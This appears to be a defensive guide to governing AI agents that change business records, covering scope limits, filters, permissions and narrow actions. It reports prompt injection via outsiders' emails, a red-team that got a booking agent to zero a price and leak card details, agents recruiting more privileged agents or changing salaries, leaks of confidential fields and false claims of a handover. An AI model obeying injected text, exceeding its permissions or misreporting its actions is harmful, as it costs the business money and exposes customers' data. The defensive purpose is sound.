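# Governing AI agents that change business records: limits on scope and actions, human approval and change control

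## How an AI agent comes to change a business record

Companies typically keep customers, orders and complaints in a customer-relationship system, and invoices and supplier accounts in finance software. Each is a system of record, meaning the company treats its entries as the official version of the facts. The rest of the business acts on those entries without checking them again. The warehouse ships on the date in the order, and the payment run sends money to the account number in the supplier's record, so one wrong entry can cause a missed delivery or a payment to the wrong account.

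Until recently, people and programs that follow fixed rules made nearly all changes to business records. Companies now let AI agents make some of them. An agent is software in which a language model decides which steps to take and carries them out by calling operations, known as actions, such as looking up an order or updating a record. A write action is one that creates, changes or deletes a record, moves money or sends a message.

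Fixed automation can also write to records, but a programmer decides in advance what it will do, such as creating a credit note when a parcel is returned. The same input always gives the same result. Older chatbots also follow preset rules, but in a conversation. Microsoft describes earlier designs in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, as using handcrafted conversation topics, rigid branching and hand-written logic for collecting each missing detail. A language model that answers a single prompt handles language far better, but it only produces text. An agent combines the model's ability to interpret requests flexibly with the automation's ability to change records. Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering*, written for people who build agents on its Agentforce platform, defines an agent as software that decides what to do next and how, then acts "with or without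 human intervention".

An agent can also start without a person prompting it. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio agents can start on a schedule or when a database record changes. One agent's change to a record can therefore trigger another agent.

The consultancy McKinsey has the best recent figures on how widely companies use AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. These figures cover all kinds of agents, including those that write code and never use customer files. The shares are much lower for individual business functions. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's summary of the same survey, gives 9 percent of all respondents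 for service operations and 5 percent for strategy and corporate finance. The survey ran online, and its 1,719 respondents reported on their own organisations. Official statistics run lower than many business surveys. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that about 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees were using any AI technology in June 2026.

### A retailer's customer-service agent

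For example, a retailer's AI customer-service agent might be able to read orders, change delivery dates, issue refunds, edit suppliers' bank details and email customers. All of these are write actions except reading orders, which changes nothing.

Changing delivery dates and issuing refunds are normal parts of a customer-service agent's job. Permission to edit suppliers' bank details is odd, since no customer will ever need it; perhaps someone granted it for convenience because supplier queries arrive in the same inbox. Any damage from changing a supplier's account number also comes late, at the next payment run, which may be weeks after the conversation that caused the change. The risk of emailing customers is less obvious, but an email cannot be unsent, and a message in the retailer's name may promise something the retailer never agreed to. The retailer may never have considered whether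 a customer-service agent should be able to edit bank details or email customers.

### One request, from message to reply

Salesforce publishes a twelve-step sequence for how its platform handles a customer's message, such as a request to refund a kettle that arrived cracked. The sequence shows where a company can intervene.

**The message arrives (step 1)** and invokes the agent. Controls at this step cover who or what may start the agent and which account's permissions apply while it runs. That account, the agent identity, may be the user's own or one that belongs to the agent. ServiceNow, whose platform runs IT and staff-service work for large companies, lets a designer set who can invoke an agent and what data it can then reach, according to the product's entry in AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, part of a public catalogue of agent products.

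**The platform chooses a topic (steps 2 and 3).** A topic is a named area of requests with its own instructions and actions. The retailer might have topics for deliveries, returns and supplier accounts. The platform compares the customer's message with each topic's name and description and picks the closest match. In the older version of the builder, which Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* covers, the platform uses nothing else at this stage, and a message that matches no topic gets a default classification. A topic called "Transactions" is therefore likely to attract unrelated messages. The right control here is a filter, a coded condition that removes a topic from the model's options until the condition is met. A filter on the supplier topic would keep the kettle customer's message out of that topic, however she phrased it.

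**Fixed steps run first (steps 4 and 5).** Before the model evaluates the request, the platform runs any actions scripted for that topic. The retailer could require an identity check and an order lookup here, and the model could not skip them. Filters can also hide individual actions at this stage, so the refund action stays hidden until there is a verified order number. Only the agent builder that Salesforce introduced in December 2025 supports this scripting. Agents built in the older builder rely on filters and on code inside the actions.

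**Instructions and available actions go to the model (step 6).** The platform assembles a prompt from the topic's scope, its instructions, the list of available actions and the conversation so far. Instructions are guidance in ordinary language, which the model usually but not always follows. If the retailer writes "never refund more than £50", that sentence is added to the prompt as text, and nothing enforces it. Salesforce tells its customers that instructions are non-deterministic and do not replace coded business rules.

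**The model picks an action and fills in its parameters (step 7).** It can ask the customer for more detail, answer her directly or call an action. If it calls the refund action, it also has to supply the parameters, which are the values the action needs. Here they are the order, the amount and the reason. The model can get the action or the values wrong independently. For example, it can rightly decide on a refund but attach it to the customer's other order, or enter £390 for a £39 kettle.

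**The action runs (steps 8 and 9).** The platform executes the call and collects the result. The most valuable place for a control is between steps 7 and 8, when the proposal is complete and specific but nothing has happened yet. Code outside the model could compare the refund amount with the order total (a rule check). The agent could ask the customer to agree (a confirmation), or hold the refund until an authorised member of staff permits it (an approval). Salesforce's published sequence goes straight from the model's decision to execution, so a builder who wants any of these controls has to add it in the script or in the action's own code.

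Other vendors make the stop more visible. Microsoft tells builders to decide in advance which actions can run freely, which need the user's approval and which need sign-off outside the conversation. For payments and deletions, it suggests either using a fixed flow with no AI interpretation or making the action unavailable to the planner. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026) explains that a builder can mark an individual action "supervised", so that it runs only with human oversight. Beneath these controls, the system of record can also reject a change that the agent identity has no permission to make.

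**Follow-up logic runs and the result returns (steps 10 and 11).** A script can force a further action after the refund, such as writing an entry in a log. The result then goes back to the model, which selects another action, a question or a reply. One message about a kettle can therefore lead to a refund, a changed delivery date for the replacement and an email, each from a separate decision by the model. A control that checks only the customer's opening message misses the later decisions and may miss the first one too.

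**The reply goes out (step 12).** Before sending the reply, the platform checks that it is based on information from the actions or instructions, follows the instructions and stays within the topic's scope. In the older builder, a reply that fails is tried again, and if no version passes, the customer gets a standard message that the agent can't help. This check covers only the reply and does not protect the record. The refund went through at step 8, so a customer could in principle get her money along with a message declining her request. Microsoft's equivalent, a hook that lets builders edit a drafted answer before it goes out, comes equally late, so it doesn't protect the record either.

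This sequence assumes that the company's own agent makes the change, which is no longer a safe assumption. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Salesforce launched a plug-in on 2 December 2026 that lets staff update their sales pipelines by asking ChatGPT, after similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. A Salesforce marketing executive said that companies' existing permissions, workflows and controls carry through to the plug-in. That is plausible for permissions on the record, but less so for an instruction that the retailer wrote for its own customer-service agent, because the instruction is in that agent's prompt and an outside assistant has a different prompt. Limits set on the record therefore cover more callers than limits written into one agent's prompt.

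### What the platforms call the parts

The three vendors have much the same parts but keep renaming them. Salesforce used "topic" until April 2026 and now uses "subagent", although some of its diagrams still use the old term. In Copilot Studio, a topic is a reusable conversation path. This is narrower than Salesforce's term because a Copilot Studio agent can also call actions that belong to no topic. ServiceNow has no exact counterpart. It advises giving each agent one discrete task and coordinating several agents through what its *AI Agent Studio (legacy)* (2026) calls an agentic workflow.

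ServiceNow and Microsoft use "tool" for what Salesforce calls an "action". Microsoft also used "action" in an older version of its help page, with an almost identical definition. The part that plans the next step is called the Reasoning Engine in Salesforce and the orchestrator in Copilot Studio.

A Copilot Studio tutorial may be out of date if it was written before June 2026, when Microsoft released a rebuilt version. The trade site Cloud Wars reports that the new main view shows instructions, skills, tools and knowledge together. Agents made the old way still run alongside the new ones, according to Collab365's *Microsoft rebuilds Copilot Studio for multi-step agents*, so a company may well use both sets of terms at once.

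### Three sources of harm

Suppose the kettle customer does receive £390. The entry in the finance system looks the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on which of three things went wrong.

The model may simply have misread a number or confused two orders, even though nobody misled it and the retailer had set everything up sensibly. ServiceNow warns that its application may not always produce accurate, complete or appropriate information, and it leaves the customer responsible for testing and human oversight, especially in areas such as finance and employment. Better instructions make such errors rarer but can't rule them out, for the reason Salesforce gives. Catching the rest takes a check outside the model, such as one that rejects a £390 refund on a £39 order.

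Text the retailer did not write may also have steered the model. The prompt at step 6 contains the retailer's instructions along with the customer's message and anything an action has fetched, such as a supplier's email. A model can treat a passage in the message or the fetched text as an instruction and act on it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The AI Agent Index notes research by the security firm AppOmni on conditions that would allow prompt injection among ServiceNow's agents, and classes the work as risk research, not as a report of an incident. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle is a separate problem for the retailer's ordinary returns policy, since she could tell a human clerk the same lie. The retailer's worst exposure to manipulation is the supplier record. If the agent reads emails from outsiders and can also edit bank details, an outsider's email could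 lead it to redirect the retailer's payments. The missing control in that case is one that keeps outsiders' text from influencing changes to bank details.

The third possibility is that the agent did exactly what its configuration allowed, and the configuration was wrong. Configuration covers everything that sets the agent's behaviour: topics, instructions, actions, filters, permissions, knowledge sources and the version of the model. Some faults are slight. Microsoft warns that overlapping descriptions can cause an agent to try several things at once. Salesforce's recommended action descriptions include one for an action that updates a customer's phone number, but creates a new record if it finds no match. That may be what a company wants, but a reviewer who saw only the action's name, UpdateCustomerPhoneNumber, would not expect it to create customer records.

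Code can be misconfigured too, as the same guide accidentally shows. Its sample refund action is supposed to reject orders more than thirty days old. The code counts the days from today to the order date, and in Apex, Salesforce's programming language, that count is negative for any past date. A negative number never exceeds thirty, so the code as printed would send a return slip for an order from five years ago. The code also takes the order date as a parameter instead of reading it from the order record. If the model fills in that parameter, the rule checks a date that the model supplied.

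The sources of harm can also combine. An outsider's email can get a customer-service agent to redirect a supplier's payment only if someone has given the agent permission to edit bank details. The agent would need the same permission to enter a wrong account number by mistake. Removing that permission prevents both, even if the model doesn't improve.

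## Limiting what the agent may be asked about

The earliest a company can stop an unwanted request is before it reaches a topic that could carry it out. The retailer wants its agent to take questions about deliveries and returns and decline requests for tax advice. It also wants no customer message to reach supplier accounts. To do this, it can write clear topic descriptions, hide topics behind filters and restrict what the agent looks up.

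### How a message reaches a topic

A Salesforce topic has a name and description, which the platform uses to choose the topic, and a scope, which sets out what the agent may and may not do within it. Salesforce tells developers that the agent uses the scope only once it is inside the topic. If a retailer writes "do not handle supplier queries" in the scope of its returns topic, supplier queries can therefore still reach the topic, and the model then has to decline them.

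The retailer should also check what its agent can do with a message that falls into the default classification. Sending such messages to a general-purpose topic with a dozen actions is risky, whereas asking the customer to rephrase is harmless.

The retailer might describe its returns topic in either of these ways:

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Description (for choosing the topic) | Help with returns. | Help customers send back goods they bought from us, or get a refund for goods that arrived faulty. |
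| Scope (for use inside the topic) | Handle return questions and issues. | Explain the returns policy, check the status of a return and refund faulty goods. Do not create orders or change payment details. Pass anything else to a member of staff. |

The vague scope gives the model no reason to refuse when a customer who came about a return then asks to change the card on her account.

Precise wording can greatly reduce the changes an agent makes outside its scope. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes a test in which three coding agents each did 128 tasks twice, the second time with a statement of what the request authorised. The agents made changes outside that scope in 13, 54 and 24 tasks the first time, and in none the second. Each statement covered a single request, however, whereas a topic's scope has to fit whatever customers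 ask over months. Strict wording can also cause problems. Salesforce warns that an agent may read a "never" too broadly or get stuck trying to satisfy an "always". It advises using such words sparingly, although one of the model scope statements in its guide contains a "never".

Messages go to the wrong place when topic descriptions overlap. If the retailer has one topic for returns and another for order problems, a message about a cracked kettle fits both. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, measured the effect in a workplace assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools, many of them near-duplicates. They scored the models with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong choices and missed ones. On requests that did not name a tool, GPT-5.4's score fell from 58 percent with 51 tools to 42 percent with all 584. With the full set, 19 percent of its choices sent a specific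 request to a general-purpose agent. Giving the model only the 20 closest tools cut that to 4 percent.

A retailer with six topics has a much easier problem, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. But a small company can easily make the mistake of creating a catch-all topic, since refund requests will end up in a topic called "General help".

Salesforce recommends revising the names and descriptions as the first remedy for misrouting. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) warns against doing this by listing every possible example, because the router would then hold a near-complete copy of what each specialist agent knows, including material that should stay in one department.

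Misrouting can also let the wrong agent judge a request. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), a study of companies' multi-agent systems, only one agent could read the policy that governed the case. The router failed to choose that agent in 149 of 240 episodes. The agent caught the decisive clause in 84 percent of its reviews, compared with 35 percent for the generalist that received most of the work.

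### Hiding a topic until the customer is verified

A filter takes the choice away from the model. In Salesforce's standard example, the account and payment topics are available only when a variable called authenticationStatus equals "verified". For a customer who wants to change her card, the filter works like this:

1. The conversation starts with the variable empty.
2. She asks to change her card. The platform checks the filter, finds the condition unmet and drops the account and payment topics from the list of candidates.
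3. The platform matches her message against the topics that remain. The retailer needs a visible topic for identity checks at this point, or she will land in the default.
4. An action sends a code to her registered phone, checks what she types and stores "verified" in the variable.
5. At her next message the condition holds, the hidden topics reappear and she can change the card.

Salesforce's context variables keep the value they had when the session began, so the retailer can use them for a customer who logged in before opening the chat. To record a check that happens during the chat, the retailer needs a custom variable, which actions can update.

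The same rule might be written as an instruction to the model, such as "Verify the customer before discussing her account." The model would usually comply, but its compliance can weaken during a conversation, whereas a filter applies the same condition to every message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakening in a staff-helpdesk agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. The agent normally refused 99.6 percent of plainly off-topic questions, but only 53 percent just after it had accepted an off-topic question disguised as a relevant one.

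How well a filter protects records depends on its condition. Salesforce's other example hides the order actions until the order-number variable has a value, but any order number meets that condition, including another customer's. Similarly, "verified" establishes who the customer is but not that the order is hers, so the action's own code has to check ownership. The verification code, not the model, must set the "verified" variable. If the model can set it because a customer says she has already passed the checks, the filter is no stronger than an instruction.

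### Limiting what the agent can look up

Even a legitimate question can lead the agent to records the customer should not see. Salesforce's current builder therefore allows filters on retrievers, the components that fetch documents for an answer. In Salesforce's example, when a bank customer asks about her mortgage, the model receives only mortgage documents, and the action that fetches her interest rate can read only her account. Field permissions, covered in the next section, similarly restrict access to individual fields.

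The alternative is to let the agent see everything and rely on it to refuse requests for confidential information. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Salesforce researchers, tested this approach on two Salesforce test systems filled with invented records, one for a company selling to businesses and one for a company selling to consumers. Agents could query the records freely. For each system, the researchers wrote 240 questions that an agent should refuse, such as requests for another customer's phone number or for unpublished pricing rules. A GPT-4o judge counted the refusals.

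On the business system, each of the nine models refused less than 3 percent of these questions under the standard prompt, which had no guidelines on sensitive data. With guidelines added, GPT-4o refused 34 percent in single exchanges and 27 percent in longer conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate in single exchanges rose from almost zero to 24 percent, but its score on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39 to 33 percent.

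These scores are out of date. The nine models are from 2025 or earlier, and the journal version, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports the same main findings.

Newer models still leak sensitive data. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026, running each three times on 41 tasks in simulated companies. Eighteen models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience at least once, and this happened in 249 of the 2,304 answered runs. In one task, a customer asks about the health of her account, and the answer appears next to a confidential score for the risk that she will not renew. Twelve models gave her the score at least once, and seven did so in all three runs.

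On a group of tasks involving confidential fields and misleading documents, Claude Opus 5.5 went wrong in 3 of 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 12. Sadon and colleagues recommend enforcing data rules outside the model, for example by checking every outgoing reply for confidential fields. Restricting what the retriever returns is safer still, where the retailer can do it, because the agent then has no confidential score to repeat.

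Discretion also makes agents less useful. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four items that a recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. The nine models, most of them now old, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16 to 51 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but left out nearly half of what the recipient needed.

A strict confidentiality instruction is still worth writing. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents running on seven open-weight models disclosed a piece of personal information in 71 percent of cases when the prompt had no confidentiality sentence. A moderate sentence cut that to 29 percent and a strict one to 1 percent. At thousands of conversations a day, a 1 percent rate would still produce leaks daily.

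### Two kinds of mistake

Any scope check can let in out-of-scope messages and refuse legitimate ones. Suppose the retailer's agent receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 3 percent, or 300, are out of scope. If the agent lets in 5 percent of those, it accepts 15 and refuses 285. If it also refuses 2 percent of the 9,700 legitimate messages, that adds 194 mistaken refusals. About four in ten of the day's 479 refusals are then mistakes, even with low error rates, because legitimate messages are so much more common.

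The check keeps out 285 of the 300 out-of-scope messages that would otherwise get in, but it also makes 194 wrong refusals. It is therefore worth having if the average out-of-scope message would do more than about two-thirds as much harm as a wrong refusal. A request for a poem probably does less harm than that, since answering it costs the retailer a few pence and perhaps causes some embarrassment, whereas a wrongly refused customer with a broken kettle may shop elsewhere next time. An out-of-scope message probably does more harm than a wrong refusal when the topic can move money, because one bad payment could do more damage than a whole day of wrong refusals. The retailer should therefore be lenient with general questions and strict about entry to topics with serious write actions.

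Three studies give measured error rates:

- Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used 17,201 invented pairs of agent instructions and user messages. They compared GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse off-topic questions, with a small classifier trained for the purpose.
- Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, used 4,500 messages covering 150 kinds of request, plus 1,000 that fitted none of them. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no task-specific training, with a trained classifier called RoBERTa.
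- Lei and colleagues set up 21 single-purpose agents on each model. They gave every agent 50 relevant questions and 3,351 exam questions that had nothing to do with its job.

The table applies the studies' error rates to one day at the retailer. The first two studies do not report wrong refusals directly, so their wrong-refusal figures are calculated from their published scores. The calculation for Chua and colleagues assumes that half the test messages were off-topic.

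| System | Out-of-scope messages let in (of 300) | Legitimate messages refused (of 9,700) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only (Chua and colleagues) | 9 | about 600 |
| Trained classifier (Chua and colleagues) | 3 | about 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Rodrigues and Vas) | 43 | about 340 |
| RoBERTa classifier (Rodrigues and Vas) | 126 | about 23 |
| GPT-5 (Lei and colleagues) | 5 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lei and colleagues) | 15 | 18 |

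The tests differ too much to rank systems across studies. Exam questions, for example, are easy to recognize as out of scope. When Lei and colleagues disguised them as relevant requests, GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98 to 63 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's stayed at 95 percent. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores are also out of date. Comparisons within each study are more useful. RoBERTa accepted about three times as many out-of-scope messages as Claude Haiku 4.5 but wrongly refused far fewer customers, and a company could reasonably prefer either.

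A trained classifier usually gives a probability, so the retailer can set a stricter cut-off for some topics than for others. Tightening a prompt has less predictable effects. After each message, Lei and colleagues added a reminder to follow the agent's original instructions. This helped most of the models they tested, but it cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma 3 27B accepted from 74 percent to 37 percent.

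Wrong refusals may also affect some customers more than others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) raises this risk about its own method. Language is one likely cause. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the agents built on Mistral's 24B model accepted 73 percent of legitimate questions in English and 49 percent in Hindi.

### After a refusal

The 194 customers need another way to get help. When the agent refuses a request, it should say plainly that it can't help and offer to pass the customer to a person who can, along with the conversation so that she doesn't have to start again. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-triage agent that does part of this. When a customer shows signs of vulnerability or wants to end the chat, a separate agent directs them to a better route, such as a direct line to a specialist team. The developers test each kind of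 handover with a set of trigger phrases and measure how often it succeeds. The system also blocks messages that are not in English, which makes a good handover even more important for those customers.

A request must actually be handed over before the agent tells the customer that it has been. In some of Sadon and colleagues' refund tasks, one possible wrong reply was to tell the customer that the request had gone to the finance team, when the agent had no way to send it there. The retailer's code should create the ticket before letting the agent mention it.

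Each refusal should also leave a log entry with the message, the topics available at the time, the reason for refusing and where the customer went next. Staff can then estimate the wrong-refusal rate by reading a sample. In the example, a sample of 200 refusals would contain about 80 mistakes. Sampling works much less well for finding out-of-scope messages that the agent wrongly accepted, because there are only 15 among about 9,500 accepted messages and a sample of 200 would probably contain none. The retailer has to measure that rate with prepared test messages, which it can rerun whenever the configuration changes.

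### Requests that are in scope and still go wrong

An agent that handles only permitted requests, such as a refund for a cracked kettle, can still enter £390 for a £39 kettle. Tests of what an agent will discuss reveal little about such errors. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks for customer-record systems mostly grade answers rather than whether the agent changed the record correctly and within policy. Good behaviour in conversation also may not carry over to actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that five open models, when given tools, made unsafe calls on 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

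Current models also make mistakes in ordinary support work. Sadon and colleagues' six refund and order tasks included telling apart two similar customer accounts and handling a demand for a refund above the agent's limit. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which had done well with confidential fields, had 12. A support agent should handle all of these requests, so limits on scope would not have prevented any of the violations.

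## Limiting what the agent is able to do

An agent can change a record only if it has an action that makes the change and runs under an account with permission to make it, so removing either the action or the permission prevents the change. The underlying rule is least privilege, which means an account should have only the access its job requires.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Agents that serve staff usually use the permissions of the person asking. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, a set of rules for developers who package actions for other companies, an employee-facing agent runs its actions as the employee who typed the request. ServiceNow's agents do the same by default, according to *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. The agent then can't do anything the employee couldn't do by hand, and the system can trace each change to that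 employee.

The weakness is that most employees have permission to do far more than any one request needs. Suppose the retailer's finance director asks a general office agent to summarise her unread emails. While it works, the agent also has her permissions to release payments and edit supplier accounts. If it has actions for those jobs, it could move money by mistake. The same mistake would fail in a junior clerk's session because the clerk doesn't have those permissions.

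A customer-service agent usually can't use the customer's permissions, because the customer has no account in the retailer's order system. Salesforce runs such agents under their own account. Any customer may write in, so that account must be able to open every customer's orders. Its permissions therefore can't prevent one customer from accessing another's orders, and the action the agent runs has to enforce that restriction.

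Agents that run with nobody present need their own account as well. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amanda Grady, a ServiceNow vice president, as saying that a fully autonomous agent needs "its own distinct identity and its own distinct set of permissions". ServiceNow calls such an account an "AI user" and recommends it where an agent needs privileges that the person using it lacks. For example, an employee who can't open the payroll table might reasonably ask an HR agent for her own payslip. But if one of the agent's actions is badly designed, anyone allowed to start the agent could see everyone else's payslips too.

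In Copilot Studio, an agent's tools can also run on the credentials of whoever built it. Microsoft warns that users may then see information or do things that only the builder's account permits. If a finance manager builds an agent for looking up invoices and shares it with the sales team, the sales team may get the same access to the finance system that she has. Copilot Studio allows both user and builder credentials by default.

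An administrator can turn off builder credentials, but then every tool call needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. The change applies immediately to existing agents, so the retailer should first find out which overnight jobs depend on builder credentials.

### Capping the agent at the overlap

A safer arrangement gives the agent only the permissions that both it and the person have. Microsoft does this in a preview feature of Business Central, its accounting and operations software. In Microsoft's example, the user and the agent may both read and modify customer records, so the agent can do only those two things for her. It can't delete customer records or post sales orders for her because it lacks those permissions, and it can't read stock items for her because she lacks that permission.

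ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) describes a similar control. An administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent runs with whichever of the user's roles are on the list. If the finance director has roles for orders, payments and supplier accounts, and the list contains only the orders role, the agent can't access payments even in her session.

Role masking is only as precise as the roles. If the orders role includes permission to change prices, an agent with that role can change them too. Masking also isn't available for an agent that runs as an AI user, which keeps every role its account has, so the retailer has to choose the roles for those accounts with particular care.

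Restricting who may start an agent is different from limiting what the agent can do. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) warns that people commonly confuse the two. If only HR staff can open the HR agent, a warehouse worker can't misuse it, but the agent can still do just as much damage when an HR officer makes a confusing request.

### When the work changes hands

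When an agent in Business Central gets stuck, it can ask for help, and the task then continues with the permissions of whoever answers. Suppose a stock clerk starts a task, the agent asks about an unclear invoice and the finance manager replies. From then on, the agent can do anything that its own permissions and the manager's both allow, even if the clerk's don't. The agent's own permissions are the only limit that stays the same throughout, so the retailer should set them on the assumption that a senior colleague will answer.

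Something similar can happen when one agent hands work to another. In ServiceNow, a workflow can call an agent, which in turn calls a tool. If everything runs as the employee, her roles can only shrink along the way. If the workflow runs as an AI user, the later checks start from the AI user's roles instead. Here is what happens when an employee with only a basic staff role starts a workflow that calls an HR agent:

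| | Workflow runs as the employee | Workflow runs as an AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Roles the workflow has | Staff | Staff, HR, payroll |
| Roles on the HR agent's approved list | HR, payroll | HR, payroll |
| Roles the HR agent gets | None | HR, payroll |

With the AI user, the platform checks the employee's own roles only once, when she tries to start the workflow. A company that uses this arrangement should make that check strict, because no later step checks whether she should have access to payroll.

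The Hacker News reports that AppOmni found ServiceNow agents could, under certain default settings, recruit more privileged agents to do work beyond their own task. It adds that ServiceNow described this behaviour as intended, then made its documentation clearer about the risks.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents' permissions and argues that authority should narrow at every hand-off. If an agent asked to summarise invoices passes the job to a finance agent, the finance agent should be able to read those invoices but not pay them. In practice, the read-only restriction may get lost on the way, leaving the payment system with only a valid credential to check. The paper describes narrowing as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus, and the technical schemes for it are new.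 The retailer can get much of the benefit in a cruder way, by not connecting its customer-service agent to any agent that can pay suppliers.

### Objects, records and fields

Salesforce administrators can set permissions at three levels. Object permissions separately control whether an account can create, read, update or delete records of a given type, such as orders. Sharing rules determine which records of that type the account can reach. Field-level security controls access to individual fields.

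The retailer could use these controls to remove its customer-service agent's access to supplier accounts. The agent could read and update orders but not delete them. Within an order, the delivery date would be editable, the price read-only and the fraud notes hidden. Sharing rules help less here because this agent serves every customer. They are more useful for an agent that handles only one region or brand.

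Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* recommends building these permissions from scratch, starting with a written list of what the agent has to do. In its example, a company connects Claude to Salesforce so that it can identify customers and read their support history. Claude needs read access to accounts, contacts and the relevant fields of support cases. A busy administrator might instead reuse the permissions of a customer-service representative, which would also expose the sales pipeline, billing data and internal notes.

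The guide covers outside assistants, which can use any create, read, update or delete permission that the user has, whereas a conventional integration can do only what its programming interface offers. Object and field permissions are therefore the main limit on these assistants. Restricting those permissions also suits the retailer's own agent, although setting them for each field of an order is tedious. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* leaves this work to the company deploying the agent and advises reviewing the permissions regularly.

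*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, shows what can happen when an agent's permissions are too broad. Tenable's researchers built a travel-booking agent and filled it with invented customer data. The agent could update reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, but its permission to do this also covered the price. The researchers got the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0 despite its restrictive instructions. A read-only price field would have prevented this regardless of the model's output.

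Tenable advises limiting write access to particular fields, even if a company has to split its data store to do so. For example, the travel company could keep prices in a separate list that the agent can read but not edit.

ServiceNow found a comparable fault in one of its own agents. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports an interview that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. During an internal security test in 2025, ServiceNow's staff got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. The agent could reach a function that wrote to pay records, and nothing stopped it from using that function, although nobody had intended it to.

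This is a second-hand account with little technical detail, and it is unclear, for example, whether the agent ran under the account of the person asking or its own. But the design fault is clear enough. An agent that tells staff how much leave they have left needs to read leave balances, and it doesn't need a function that can write to pay records.

### A general action and a narrow one

Field permissions can stop the customer-service agent from editing prices, but they still let it edit the delivery date on anyone's order. The design of the action can limit which orders it can edit.

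A general "update record" action takes four parameters: the type of record, the record's ID, the field and the new value. A narrow "change delivery date" action takes an order number and a date. The table is for an agent whose account has broad permissions, as Tenable's did.

| What the model tries to do | With "update record" | With "change delivery date" |
|---|---|---|
| Move the customer's delivery to Friday | Works | Works |
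| Set the price of her order to £0 | Works | Impossible, as the action has no parameter for a price |
| Change a supplier's account number | Works | Impossible, as the action only reaches orders |
| Move another customer's delivery | Works | Fails, if the code checks whose order it is |
| Move her delivery to the wrong Friday | Works | Works |

Restricting an agent to a narrow action doesn't make the model more accurate, but it limits the damage from a mistake. In the last row, the worst result is that a kettle arrives late.

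Salesforce publishes a design for an action that looks up an order, and the retailer can adapt it to change a delivery date:

1. The customer proves who she is, and the verification code stores her customer ID in a variable.
2. The model calls the action with an order number and a date. The platform adds the customer ID from the variable, so neither she nor the model can supply a different one.
3. The action's code looks up that customer. If the ID is empty or matches nobody, it returns an error.
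4. The code fetches her orders only and searches them for the order number. Another customer's order number therefore finds nothing.
5. The code writes the new date to the delivery-date field of that one order.

Salesforce doesn't let packaged actions accept user-controlled record IDs, object names or field names, which rules out an "update record" action like the one in the table. A customer can safely supply the order number in step 2 because of step 4.

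It is better to restrict the account's permissions as well as the action. If the action is narrow but the account can edit prices, the protection lasts only until someone adds a general update action for convenience, perhaps a year later and without knowing why the first action was so limited.

### Limits inside the action

An action's code can also reject values that make no sense. The date action could accept only days in the next two weeks when the retailer delivers to that postcode, and the refund action could require a reason from a fixed list. Salesforce advises developers to treat any text that a model generates as untrusted and to check its length, characters and numerical range before other code uses it. These checks are better at catching nonsense than plausible mistakes. For example, if a customer has two recent orders and the agent chooses the wrong one, a format check won't detect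 the error because both order numbers have the right format.

A maximum amount per refund prevents only some overpayments. A £50 cap in the refund action would have blocked the £390 refund on a £39 kettle, but it would still allow a £49 refund on the same kettle. Only a rule check that compares the refund with the order would catch that. The cap also applies to one call at a time, so eight calls could pay out £400. The retailer needs a running total for each order, and probably for each customer, kept in the refund system where the model can't alter it.

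Tenable's booking agent had the same weakness when reading records. Its designers chose an action that fetched one reservation rather than many, expecting each customer to see only one at a time. When the researchers asked for several reservations, the agent called the action several times and returned card details from all of them. The worse fault was that the action never checked whose reservation it was fetching.

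Limiting how many records an agent can change at once can reduce the damage from a misunderstanding. Agentforce Coworker, a Salesforce assistant for staff, can create or update up to 15 records in one command, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. If someone asks it to close her old sales leads and it misinterprets "old", she has at most 15 records to repair rather than her whole list. She might also read through 15 proposed changes before confirming them, but she is unlikely to read 1,500. The limit applies to each command, though, so a user who gives 20 commands can still change 300 records.

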